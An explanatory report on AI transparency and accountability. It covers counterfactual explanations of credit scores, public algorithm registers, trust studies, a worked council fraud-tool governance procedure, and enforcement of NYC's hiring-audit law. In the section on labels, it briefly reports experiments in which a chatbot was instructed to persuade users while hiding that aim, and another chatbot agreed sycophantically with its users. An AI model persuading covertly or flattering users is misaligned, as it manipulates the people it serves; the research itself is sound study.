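The EU's highest court clarified the GDPR right to an explanation in a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) recounts that an algorithm had judged a woman too financially unreliable for a small phone contract. The company refused to explain the result, citing trade secrets among other defences. The court ruled that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her, in a form she could understand. A complex formula would not be enough.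 The court suggested that the company might instead tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

BEUC, which represents consumer groups, wants regulators to read Article 86 the same way. It also wants deployers to offer explanations without waiting for a request. That would help the applicant, because she is unlikely to ask for an explanation of a tool she has never heard of.

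### An example of a counterfactual explanation

The court's suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the facts that would have led to a different result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed using such explanations for automated decisions in 2017. They are attractive because an organisation can find such a change by altering the inputs and running the system again, without publishing its formula or examining how the model works inside.

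Suppose a lender calculates a score from income and debt in thousands of pounds, and from years in the current job:

score = income − 2 × debt + 3 × years in job − 4 (for certain postcodes).

It grants loans to people who score at least 28. An applicant earns £34,000, owes £5,000, has been in her job for two years and lives in one of those postcodes. Her score is

34 − 10 + 6 − 4 = 26.

A lender tells a rejected applicant that it would have granted the loan if she had earned £2,000 more. The explanation is true and easy to understand. She learns that income counted, that she came close, and how large a rise would have been enough. But the lender could have given her several other explanations.

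| Change | New score | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| £2,000 more income in the same job | 28 | Loan granted |
| £1,000 less debt | 28 | Loan granted |
| Eight more months in the job | 28 | Loan granted |
| An address outside the listed postcodes | 30 | Loan granted |
| A new job that pays £2,000 more | 22 | Loan refused |

The first four rows are all correct, so the lender can choose which to disclose. If it mentions only income, the applicant will not learn that she would have got the loan at a different address. That could matter legally if most residents of those postcodes belong to one ethnic group. Even if software looks for the smallest change, someone still has to decide whether £1,000 of debt is a smaller change than eight months of employment.

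The last row shows how she could follow the explanation and end up worse off. She finds a job that pays £2,000 more, but her time in the job goes back to zero and her score falls by four points. The lender's statement assumed that nothing else would change. It also did not bind the lender, which may raise its threshold before she applies again.

Mistakes in the data can stay hidden too. If she earns £38,000 but the lender recorded £34,000, she earns enough for the loan, but she may not realise this unless the lender tells her which figure it used. A useful explanation would therefore list the recorded inputs and give several counterfactuals, including any that involve facts she cannot easily change.

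Lenders worry that applicants will use explanations to game the system. Carnegie Mellon University gives the example of someone who temporarily moves money into their account because a high balance raises their score. Secrecy offers only limited protection, since people can learn a good deal by applying repeatedly. Scoring people on things that affect repayment is a better defence, because an applicant who pays off £1,000 of debt to improve her score also becomes a safer borrower.

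Counterfactuals are less informative for a ranking. An accounting qualification might have moved the job applicant from 412th to 150th among these 900 people, but to a different place among the next 900. A counterfactual also explains only the tool's output. To explain the tool's role in the decision, as Article 86 requires, the employer would also have to say what the recruiter did with the ranking.

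### The UK's public register

The British government publishes information about its systems under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* explains that the standard is mandatory for central government and that each record has two parts, a plain summary for the public and a more detailed account for experts. The template has a field for the senior official responsible, so it also covers the fourth kind of disclosure.

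Compliance was slow at first. In November 2024, the Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since the government said registration would become mandatory. According to the OECD, the register had grown to 125 records by spring 2026, and the government had met its target of publishing a record for every relevant tool identified in its departments by March 2025.

That target excluded the public bodies attached to departments and any tools identified later. Local councils and police forces do not have to take part, although they make many of the decisions that affect people most directly. Departments can also withhold sensitive information. Because nobody has published a full count of the tools in use, readers cannot tell what share of them the 125 records represent.

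### Why people who disclose may lose trust

Organisations often justify disclosure as a way to earn trust, but experiments suggest that it can reduce trust. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments on trust in people and organisations that disclosed using AI in their work. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants in total, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Trust was 16% lower for a professor who disclosed using AI, 18% lower for firms and 20% lower for designers.

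Glessmer (2025) notes that the experiment with the professor, which was about grading, compared disclosing AI use with disclosing help from a teaching assistant and with disclosing nothing. This helps to separate the effect of using AI from the effect of having any help. Across the 13 experiments, disclosing AI use reduced trust whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate.

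Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), examined why disclosing AI use can reduce trust. They asked people to imagine a manager who used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates, and analysed the answers of the 76 who found this inappropriate. One complained that the manager was "outsourcing her job to an unreliable piece of technology." In a second study, 94 people read a dismissal letter from a warehouse director to a colleague. Those who learned that ChatGPT had drafted it gave the director an average trust score of 2.38, compared with 2.81 among the others. The sample was small, and people may expect more personal effort in a dismissal letter than in most office writing.

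Lower trust is not always a bad result. A job applicant who learns that software ranked her has a reason to ask whether anyone read her application, and disclosure is supposed to prompt such questions. The experiments measured how people reacted to disclosure, not whether they were right to place less trust in the person who disclosed.

Schilke and Reimann also found that people lose more trust when someone else exposes their use of AI than when they disclose it themselves. People can still have an incentive to hide it. If disclosure lowers trust by d and exposure lowers it by e, a person who cares only about being trusted will hide their use of AI whenever the chance of exposure is below d/e. If exposure lowers trust twice as much as disclosure, that threshold is one half. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and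 Reimann suggest that strict enforcement, for example with AI detectors, could make people comply. An employer that already logs the use of its tools has better evidence than a detector, which only estimates AI use from the finished text.

Long (2025), in *The disclosure dilemma*, found a similar trade-off in an experiment with 1,500 people who read public health messages. Readers who were told at the start that AI had written the messages found them less credible and retained 17% less information, but the institution kept its credibility. Those who learned about the AI only afterwards judged the institution much less trustworthy. A health agency may reasonably accept readers retaining somewhat less to avoid that loss of trust, but a 17% reduction is serious in an emergency.

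### What labels and warnings change

An AI label can make people doubt a text without changing their support for the policy it describes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults a news article about a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Half saw a statement at the end that ChatGPT had generated the article. This group rated its accuracy 0.163 points lower on a five-point scale and was less interested in the policy, but the label did not significantly affect support for it. The sample was representative of the British public, which is rare in this research. However, the experiment took place in mid-2024, when many people knew little about generative AI, and the label reduced perceived accuracy less among people who had first read an explanation of the technology.

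The closest test of Article 50 took place in the week before it began to apply. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. A third received no notice, and their views moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. Another third saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI, and their views moved about as much, by 13.1 points. The rest saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including orders to persuade them and to hide that aim, and their views moved 6.3 points.

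The plain label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew that they had talked to an AI chatbot, including those who saw no label. Labels may still help with realistic videos or cloned voices, where people may not suspect AI. Participants also had to exchange at least two messages with the chatbot, whereas people outside an experiment could read the warning and leave.

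More informative warnings do not always reduce a system's influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that tended to agree with its users, with 2,610 participants. A simple AI notice had no significant effect on how participants saw the chatbot. Warnings about its tendency to agree made them trust it slightly less, by up to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how much they followed its advice.

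These experiments measured trust, beliefs and persuasion, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a notice would help a rejected applicant find a mistake and get the decision changed.

### Seeing a system without being able to change it

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), the communication scholar Mike Ananny and the AI researcher Kate Crawford argued that transparency is not enough to hold algorithmic systems to account. They questioned two assumptions behind the case for transparency: that people who can see a system will understand it, and that people who understand it can control it.

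People may not understand what an organisation discloses. Even the engineers who built a system cannot always explain its behaviour, and a description can be out of date by the next update. An organisation can also release so much material that readers miss the important parts. People who do understand a system may have no power over it. Disclosure can then shift the work of finding, interpreting and acting on information onto individuals, while the organisation carries on as before. Ananny and Crawford wanted to hold the whole arrangement of people and software to account, rather than rely on looking inside one part of it.

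The Dutch benefits scandal supports the point about power, since the legal adviser Sandra Palmen understood what the tax authority had done wrong but could not make her superiors correct it. A job applicant has even less power, because she could receive a perfect explanation of her ranking and still have no way to make the employer read her application again.

But disclosure can protect people who never read it, because journalists, courts and regulators do. The British government's page on its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2021) lists civil society, journalists and academic researchers among the intended readers. Such readers can also find patterns that no individual could see from their own case. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used a public records request to obtain risk scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county. It reported that the software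 that produced the scores wrongly labelled black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white defendants. The company behind the software disputed the analysis, and researchers began a long debate about how to measure fairness.

Regulators can also demand information that companies do not publish. The amended AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up version, allows public bodies that protect fundamental rights to obtain documentation about high-risk systems through the market surveillance authority. The EU's AI Office can order companies under its supervision to give it access to their systems and explain them. This partly answers Ananny and Crawford's objection, because these bodies have expertise and legal powers that most applicants lack.

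Disclosures depend on what organisations choose to write down. Australian government agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many agencies' statements were hard to find or uninformative. ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* describes a university project that saves successive versions of the statements, so that journalists and researchers can see what an agency has added or removed. The project cannot detect a system that an agency never mentioned.

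## How does an organisation turn the principles into procedures?

In October 2023 New York City published an AI action plan that promised accountability, fairness and transparency, and created a post to oversee how departments carried it out. By early 2024, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI*, it had emerged that a city chatbot for small-business owners tended to give misleading advice about regulations. Besides promising accountability, an organisation needs procedures that specify who must test a chatbot's answers before launch and who can switch it off.

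As a hypothetical example, a city council receives 1,000 claims for housing benefit a month and uses a tool to score each one for the risk of fraud or error. Investigators check the 100 claims with the highest scores. For each check, the household must send payslips and bank statements, and an investigator spends about two hours on the case.

| Step | Document that results | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
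| List the systems in use | Inventory with each system's purpose, provider and department | An invoice mentions a tool that isn't on the list |
| Rank them by risk | Rating with reasons | Every system has the lowest rating |
| Assess the impact | Signed assessment, including the case against the tool | The date is later than the contract's |
| Name an owner | Letter setting out the owner's powers | The named person left in March |
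| Set conditions of use | One-page rule sheet | Investigators quote scores in letters to claimants |
| Test | Results on the council's own claims | The only results come from another city |
| Train staff | Marks from a practical exercise | Nobody can describe a case the tool gets wrong |
| Monitor | Monthly figures beside limits set in advance | The figures cross a limit and nothing happens |
| Handle incidents | Report on the cause, the people harmed and the remedy | The council learns of a fault from a newspaper |
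| Retire | Closure record | Old scores still appear in case files |

### From the inventory to the conditions of use

Listing the systems is difficult. The council's IT department knows what it installed, but it may not know about the fraud tool, which came as a free module in an upgrade that the benefits team ordered. Whoever compiles the list should go through contracts and invoices and ask every department.

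The organisation next decides which systems need the most attention. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), guidance for the British public sector, contrasts a spam filter with a model that identifies vulnerable children. The council can rank its systems by how badly a mistake would hurt someone and how easily staff could undo it. A family that loses its housing benefit may fall behind on the rent, so the fraud tool ranks high.

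The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies in a 2025 memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), that a use of AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees it. By that standard, the benefits team cannot justify a lower rating by pointing out that an investigator makes the final decision. The rule is sensible, because reviewers often defer to a tool.

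An impact assessment compares the tool with what the council would otherwise do. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, called such assessments a promising way to put principles into practice if they are, among other things, broad, repeated and open to participation. Suppose investigators check 500 past claims at random and find errors in 50. Checking 100 random claims a month would uncover about 10 errors. If checking 100 claims chosen by the tool uncovers 30, investigators find three times as many errors in the same 200 hours of work, but 70 households with correct claims still have to produce their papers. A local advice centre could tell the council what that means for someone who is paid in cash or has no printer.

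The council should finish the assessment before it signs a contract or switches on a free module, while it can still reject the tool. OMB also requires a reviewer from inside the agency who took no part in developing the system. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk, and that official must sign.

The head of benefits is the natural owner of the fraud tool. A data analyst would understand the scores better but could not order investigators to stop using them. The owner needs the power to switch off the tool the same day, without waiting for the IT department or the provider.

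The conditions of use should prevent what happened in the Dutch benefits scandal, where officials treated small mistakes as fraud. The council may use the tool only to choose claims for checking. Payments continue during a check, and nobody may use a score as evidence against a claimant. The council also checks 50 claims picked at random from the 900 that the tool did not choose, and investigators do not see the scores or know which claims the tool chose. The extra checks take 100 hours a month, but without them the council would not know what the tool misses.

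### Testing and training

The council's past investigations are poor material for a test. Investigators checked only the claims they found suspicious, so the files contain no results for the others. A tool trained on those files could score well on them just by copying the investigators' habits.

The 500 random claims are a fairer test, as long as the provider has not used them to train the tool. Suppose the tool selects 50 of them and 15 contain errors, a rate of 30% compared with 10% overall. With so few claims, the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 44%, so the council should recalculate it after three months, when investigators will have checked 300 claims the tool has selected.

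If a provider refuses to share its code or training data, OMB tells agencies to query the system and observe the outputs, or to give the provider test data and obtain the results. The council should use the first method if it can, because a provider that runs the test itself can adjust the tool to pass it.

OMB also wants training to be periodic and specific to the system. The council could give investigators 20 old claims, including several that the tool wrongly chose, and see whether they clear the right ones. Training alone does not remove automation bias, so hiding the scores probably protects claimants more than training would.

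### When should the council suspend the tool?

The council should set its performance limits before the tool goes live, because staff who have come to rely on it will make excuses for a month of poor results. Official guidance gives no number for these limits. OMB requires agencies to have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level", but leaves them to decide what that level is.

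Suppose the council's first limit is 19, so it suspends the tool if 19 or fewer of the month's 100 chosen claims contain an error. It expected 30 from the tests, but the number will vary by chance. The table gives the probability of crossing this limit, and a stricter one of 24, in any one month.

| Suspend if the number of claims with errors is | Tool works as tested (30%) | Tool has slipped to 20% | Tool has slipped to 15% |
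|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 19 or fewer | 0.9% | 46% | 89% |
| 24 or fewer | 11% | 87% | 99% |

With the limit at 19, a tool that still works as tested would cause a false alarm about once in nine years. But in more than half of all months, a tool that had slipped to 20% would not be suspended. A limit of 24 would catch that decline sooner but cause more than one false alarm a year. The council can use both limits, requiring the owner to look for a cause at 24 and switching the tool off at 19.

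Investigators find fewer errors while the tool is suspended. They check 150 random claims a month and find about 15 errors, compared with about 34 when the tool is working. If the tool starts finding fewer errors, the reason could be that claimants are making fewer mistakes, not that the tool is failing. The random checks help the council tell which explanation is right, although it needs several months of them.

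The second limit concerns who has to go through unnecessary checks. Over six months the tool chooses 600 of 6,000 claims, and 420 of the 600 turn out to be correct. Suppose 1,500 of the 6,000 claims came from households with a disabled member. If 150 of those households had an unnecessary check (10%), compared with 270 of the other 4,500 (6%), the ratio is

0.10 / 0.06 ≈ 1.67.

A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance (z ≈ 5.3). At the rate for other households, 90 disabled households would have been checked unnecessarily, so the tool led to 60 extra unnecessary checks. If the council has set its limit at 1.25, it must suspend the tool even if the tool is finding plenty of errors.

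Under the third limit, if anyone stops even one household's payment because of a score alone, the council suspends the tool until it knows how that happened.

### Incidents and retirement

Suppose the provider updates the software in June, and only 17 of that month's 100 chosen claims contain errors. The owner switches the tool off. An analyst then finds that the new version misreads the income of people paid weekly. The council should trace everyone whose claim the tool chose after the update, rather than wait for complaints, and repay any costs the checks caused. Before restarting the tool, the council needs a corrected version, a new test on random claims and the owner's signature.

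Organisations should abandon some tools permanently. Amsterdam developed a system called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation, and its engineers worked hard to remove bias against applicants from migrant backgrounds. A live pilot in 2023 cost money, but it served its purpose by showing that the system was biased against other groups and did no better than caseworkers. The city therefore abandoned the system.

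To retire its own tool, the council has to end the provider's access to claimants' data and remove old scores from case files, where they could still influence an investigator. It should keep the logs for as long as someone might appeal.

### What current guidance demands

Nothing in the four best-known guides would legally bind this city council, but each would give it something to copy.

*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, is voluntary for everyone. Its central part, the *AI RMF Core* (2023), groups the work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It covers nearly all of the council's steps, including the inventory, clear roles, testing in realistic conditions and safe retirement. It also usefully includes documenting the risks that an organisation cannot or will not measure. But NIST states that the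 actions in the framework are not a checklist, and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate.

NIST is revising the framework, and in July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The 2023 text asks organisations to have diverse teams make decisions about risk, and NIST may remove that request. The council would still have the same reason to compare disabled households with others.

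M-25-21 is stricter. Federal agencies had until April 2026 to document seven minimum practices for high-impact AI: testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, training, human oversight, a way to appeal, and feedback from users and the public. An agency that can't comply must safely stop using the system. OMB presumes that detecting fraud in government services is high-impact, although an official can argue in writing that a particular use is not.

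One weakness of the memorandum is that an agency's chief AI officer, who is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, may waive a practice that would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Agencies must report waivers to OMB and publish summaries of them, which limits the temptation to grant them too freely. Another weakness is that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a wrongly investigated claimant could not rely on it in court.

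IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards* points out that the Trump administration's rules for high-impact AI closely resemble the Biden-era rules they replaced. Agencies could therefore keep much of the work they had already done.

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that federal departments must complete before they use a system to make or support administrative decisions. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels. Higher levels carry stricter requirements, and at the top two a person must make the final decision. Departments publish the results. The council could likewise tie safeguards to the score, so that a manager can't rate a system as risky and then do nothing about it. A weakness of the assessment is that the department that wants the system also answers the questions.

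The British government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, gives public servants ten principles, including meaningful human control and managing a system throughout its life. It contains more explanation than the Canadian questionnaire but imposes fewer requirements, since it has no score that triggers particular safeguards.

| Guidance | Who must follow it | What the council could copy | What it would still have to decide |
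|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Nobody | A full list of tasks, from inventory to retirement | How much risk to accept |
| M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Independent review, a signature and a duty to stop | The level of performance that triggers a stop |
| Canada's assessment | Canadian federal departments | Safeguards that follow from a published score | Who checks the answers |
| UK AI Playbook | Nobody | Practical advice on buying and running systems | Which safeguards are compulsory |

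### What companies do in practice

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of what happens inside companies. It reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2018 and August 2025, that gathered evidence from people working on AI in industry. The team read every study without help from generative AI and sorted the findings into themes.

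Studies of practitioners have found progress. In the early studies, many developers had never tested for fairness, and some discovered bias by accident or discussed it only in casual conversation. Later studies describe specialist staff, regular tests and documentation that counts towards people's performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought their field had come to take ethics more seriously. This is better evidence of change than two surveys of different people, but it still relies on what practitioners say about their own field.

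More than 120 of the studies reported that staff lacked expertise or training, and more than 120 reported that companies gave this work too little priority. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding how they differed, then picked results that made their model look fair. Start-ups had the least time and money to spare. In finance, recruitment and healthcare, where the law already restricts discrimination, companies often formally required fairness tests without assigning anyone qualified to do them.

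More than 100 studies also found guidance too general for the work at hand. Deng and colleagues report that tools concentrate on a model's outputs and neglect earlier choices, such as which problem to solve and which data to use. The council's decision to look for overpayments but not underpayments would be one such choice, and no test of the tool's accuracy would cover it.

Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* lists four common barriers, including a lack of power to act and the habit of dividing AI development into separate modules. This division adds to the problem of many hands.

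Most of the evidence in the review comes from what people said about their work. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, while only three observed people at work and two ran controlled experiments. The review is therefore much better evidence of what practitioners believe than of which procedures reduce harm. The number of studies that mention a barrier also doesn't show how many companies face it. Most participants were Western, and only nine studies included anyone from Asia. The exact mix is uncertain because the review gives the share of studies with American participants as about 80% in one place and 38% in another. Few studies looked at generative AI.

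Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing. This gives them expertise but also a stake in the field's conclusions. The reviewers excluded research that covered only public-sector developers, so the findings may not apply to a city council. The evidence also includes few buyers or legal staff, although they often decide what a deployer can demand from a provider.

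### Do principles need what medicine has?

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) gave an early explanation for these difficulties. Many AI guidelines resemble the four principles of medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect patients' autonomy and treat people justly. Mittelstadt argued that AI development lacks four things that help such principles work in medicine.

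Common aims and a duty to put someone else's interests first are the hardest to supply. A doctor and a patient both want the patient to get well, and the doctor has a duty to act for the patient. By contrast, the council wants to recover money, the provider wants to sell software, and the claimant wants the rent paid. Mittelstadt was writing about developers, and his point is weaker for some operators. A doctor or lawyer who uses AI still owes the same duty to the patient or client, but an employed recruiter or benefits investigator usually has no comparable duty to the applicant or claimant.

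He also thought that AI lacked medicine's professional history and norms. Computing societies have had codes of ethics for decades, and the new specialist roles in Deng's review suggest that norms are developing. But nobody needs a licence to build a ranking tool, and an engineer who ignores a code of ethics can keep working. The review also describes some of the specialist jobs as insecure.

There are now many methods for putting principles into practice, but Mittelstadt's criticism that the field lacks proven ones still largely holds. Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments among 161 studies. An impact assessment may well prevent harm, but few researchers have tested whether organisations that complete one cause less harm than those that don't.

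The claim that legal and professional accountability is lacking is now the weakest of the four points. Since 2019 the EU has passed the AI Act, with fines for breaches, and courts have punished lawyers who filed invented citations. But professional discipline for the people who build AI remains rare.

Medicine also took a long time to acquire these advantages. Its four principles date from 1979, after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. AI guidelines became common only in the late 2010s, and the field could still develop similar institutions, although medicine was already an established profession when it adopted its principles.

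### The case for having principles anyway

Even if principles are too vague to direct anyone's work, the researcher Elizabeth Seger has defended them on two grounds. They are a starting point for more precise rules. A council that has committed itself to fairness, for example, then has to argue about what fairness means for disabled claimants. Principles can also change a profession's culture. Doctors once assumed that they knew best, and the principle of patient autonomy helped to make informed consent normal. People who believe in a rule's purpose are more likely to act on that purpose in cases the rule does not cover. An investigator who cares about fair treatment might object to a letter that sounds like an accusation, even if no rule mentions letters.

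Seger does not think principles can replace regulation, and the evidence supports combining them. Deng's team found that Australian practitioners often traced their awareness of fairness and transparency to their government's voluntary AI principles, while European practitioners more often mentioned the GDPR. Both voluntary principles and binding law can evidently shape what practitioners notice, but persistent staff shortages suggest that awareness alone does not secure funding.

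Yilma (2025) argues in *From Principles to Process* that interest in AI principles could fade, as it did with internet "bills of rights", unless institutions keep interpreting and developing them. Governments, companies and campaigners wrote many of these bills, especially after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance in 2013. The EU is the best example of continued development, since its 2019 ethics guidelines preceded the AI Act. Countries without such a law still rely on principles where legislation might otherwise apply.

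### Is there really a gap between principles and practice?

Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, argue that it is misleading to picture a gap between principles and practices that toolkits and guidelines must bridge. This picture implies that the two are separate, that work proceeds only from principle to practice, and that neither changes. In fieldwork with three start-ups, they found that people revised their principles as they worked, and that principles and practices affected each other.

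The council's case fits that description better than a list of ten steps suggests. The council might begin with a principle of "treating all claims equally", discover that disabled households face more unnecessary checks, and only then realise that the principle has to cover outcomes as well as rules. A good procedure should let staff report that discovery to the people who wrote the principle.

But three start-ups that were already working on their principles are a small and willing sample. The older picture is also still useful to outsiders. If the council promises an appeal and a claimant can't get one, there is a gap between what it promised and what it did, however fluid its internal discussions were.

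Herzog and Blank, in *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles-to-practice gap*, criticise demands for clear ethical rules, or for advice from hired experts, when the aim is to speed up adoption or win trust. Ethics can then become just another technical task. The ten steps carry that risk, since a council could complete every document without seriously asking whether it should score claimants at all. The impact assessment therefore has to include the case against the tool, and the person who writes that case should have no stake in the project.

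### A conflict between finding victims and avoiding profiling

Procedures cannot remove conflicts between the principles. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people from law enforcement, business, research and survivor support who worked on AI against human trafficking. All wanted to prevent exploitation, but their professions led them to notice different problems. Investigators tend to look for evidence that will support a prosecution, while support organisations put more weight on safety and care.

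Some tools search escort advertisements for signs of trafficking, but the same signs appear in advertisements by adults who have chosen sex work. Supposed signs of forced labour also appear in ordinary job advertisements for migrants. A tool that flags more advertisements in order to find more victims will therefore also expose more people to surveillance and false suspicion.

Invented figures illustrate how severe the conflict can be. Suppose 100 of 10,000 advertisements involve trafficking, and the tool flags 80 of them along with 10% of the other 9,900. Only about 7% of the 1,070 flagged advertisements would involve trafficking. If police visited everyone behind a flagged advertisement, they would visit 990 people who were not victims, some of whom might face arrest or deportation.

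An organisation could settle the conflict by making the response depend on the strength of the evidence. After a flag alone, a support organisation would offer help, and nobody would pass names to the police. Police would act when a second, independent source also indicated trafficking. If that source did so for half of the 80 real cases and 2% of the 990 false ones, police would follow up about 60 advertisements, two-thirds of which involved trafficking.

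The drawback is that 40 victims whom the tool had found would depend on the offer of help. Survivors and sex workers should have a say in whether that is acceptable, since they would bear the consequences of either kind of mistake. Do-Ngoc and Carmel likewise argue that organisations need reliable ways for affected communities' knowledge to influence a system's design.

*Responsible AI* (2026) argues that organisations must keep managing the tensions between AI's value and its responsible use, and that optimisation cannot remove them. The people in charge would still have to make a decision on trafficking leads now, record their reasons and set a date to review it. They would have grounds to change the rule if the support organisations reported after six months that frightened victims were refusing their help.

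## Who enforces the frameworks, and with what result?

Written procedures do little for a job applicant if her employer can ignore them without penalty. New York City has been trying to impose one since 2023. Its Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's early results. The City Council passed it in late 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which is responsible for enforcing it, delayed the start twice while writing the detailed rules and began on 5 July 2023.

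### What Local Law 144 requires, and how employers can fall outside it

The law puts its duties on deployers. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that an employer may use a covered tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that the tool will be used and what characteristics it assesses.

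The provider has no duty to audit its own product, partly because a city can regulate local employers more easily than software companies based elsewhere. The law also does not require an employer to act on a bad result. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144, although it might be breaching other anti-discrimination laws.

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgement. Rules from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) narrow this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors.

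If the employer of the recruiter with 900 applications gives the software's ranking 40% of the weight, and the applicant's experience and the recruiter's own reading of the application 30% each, the law applies. If the employer changes those weights to 33%, 33% and 34%, it can conclude that it needs no audit and owes applicants no notice, even though the software is the same and the shortlist may hardly change. A recruiter with 30 seconds per application will probably follow the ranking whatever the official weights are, but an outsider cannot discover that.

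The law also does not cover tools that search a bank of CVs or invite people to apply, because nobody has yet applied for a specific job. Software can therefore exclude people before the law gives them any rights.

### Null compliance

In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators at Cornell University looked for evidence that employers were complying. They searched as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on company websites, LinkedIn and Indeed. Among 391 employers, they and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

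According to *Null Compliance*, an employer with no published audit has not necessarily broken the law. It might use no hiring software, or have decided that its software was out of scope. It might also never have heard of the law, or be hiding a bad result. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. They could count the employers that had complied, but could not calculate a compliance rate because nobody knew how many employers the law covered.

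When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One employer that used such tools elsewhere had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Another had published an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool was not covered.

The study probably missed some compliance. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices employers sent to applicants. The employers also came largely from a list of firms that hired Cornell graduates, and may not resemble warehouses or restaurants.

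Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the usual warning threshold, which is suspiciously few. In a companion study, people in the audit industry said many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. Several also said clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may simply have stopped using the tool. Employers had also left out about a fifth of the ratios because the groups were too small, which the rules allow for groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Most of the missing ratios concerned indigenous people.

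### The state checks the city's work

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the city's enforcement "ineffective". The audit covered the law's first two years, to June 2025. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that DCWP received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time.

The auditors' test calls suggest that two complaints in a city of more than eight million people are not evidence that nearly every employer obeyed the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer in question. DCWP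 also asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, which an applicant is unlikely to know if the employer illegally failed to tell her about it.

DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way employers published the results. Nobody has established how many of these were actual violations. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the city was checking the employers most likely to comply and learned nothing about those that had not published audits.

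In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Mayuga told the City Council that her agency, DCWP, was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She described its approach as "education-first". Yet the auditors found that DCWP had not used its own workbook for investigations or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations, though neither would have cost much.

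DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, train staff, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all 17 possible violations. These refusals matter more than the promises because better complaint handling helps only people who already suspect a violation.

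### What the city has done since

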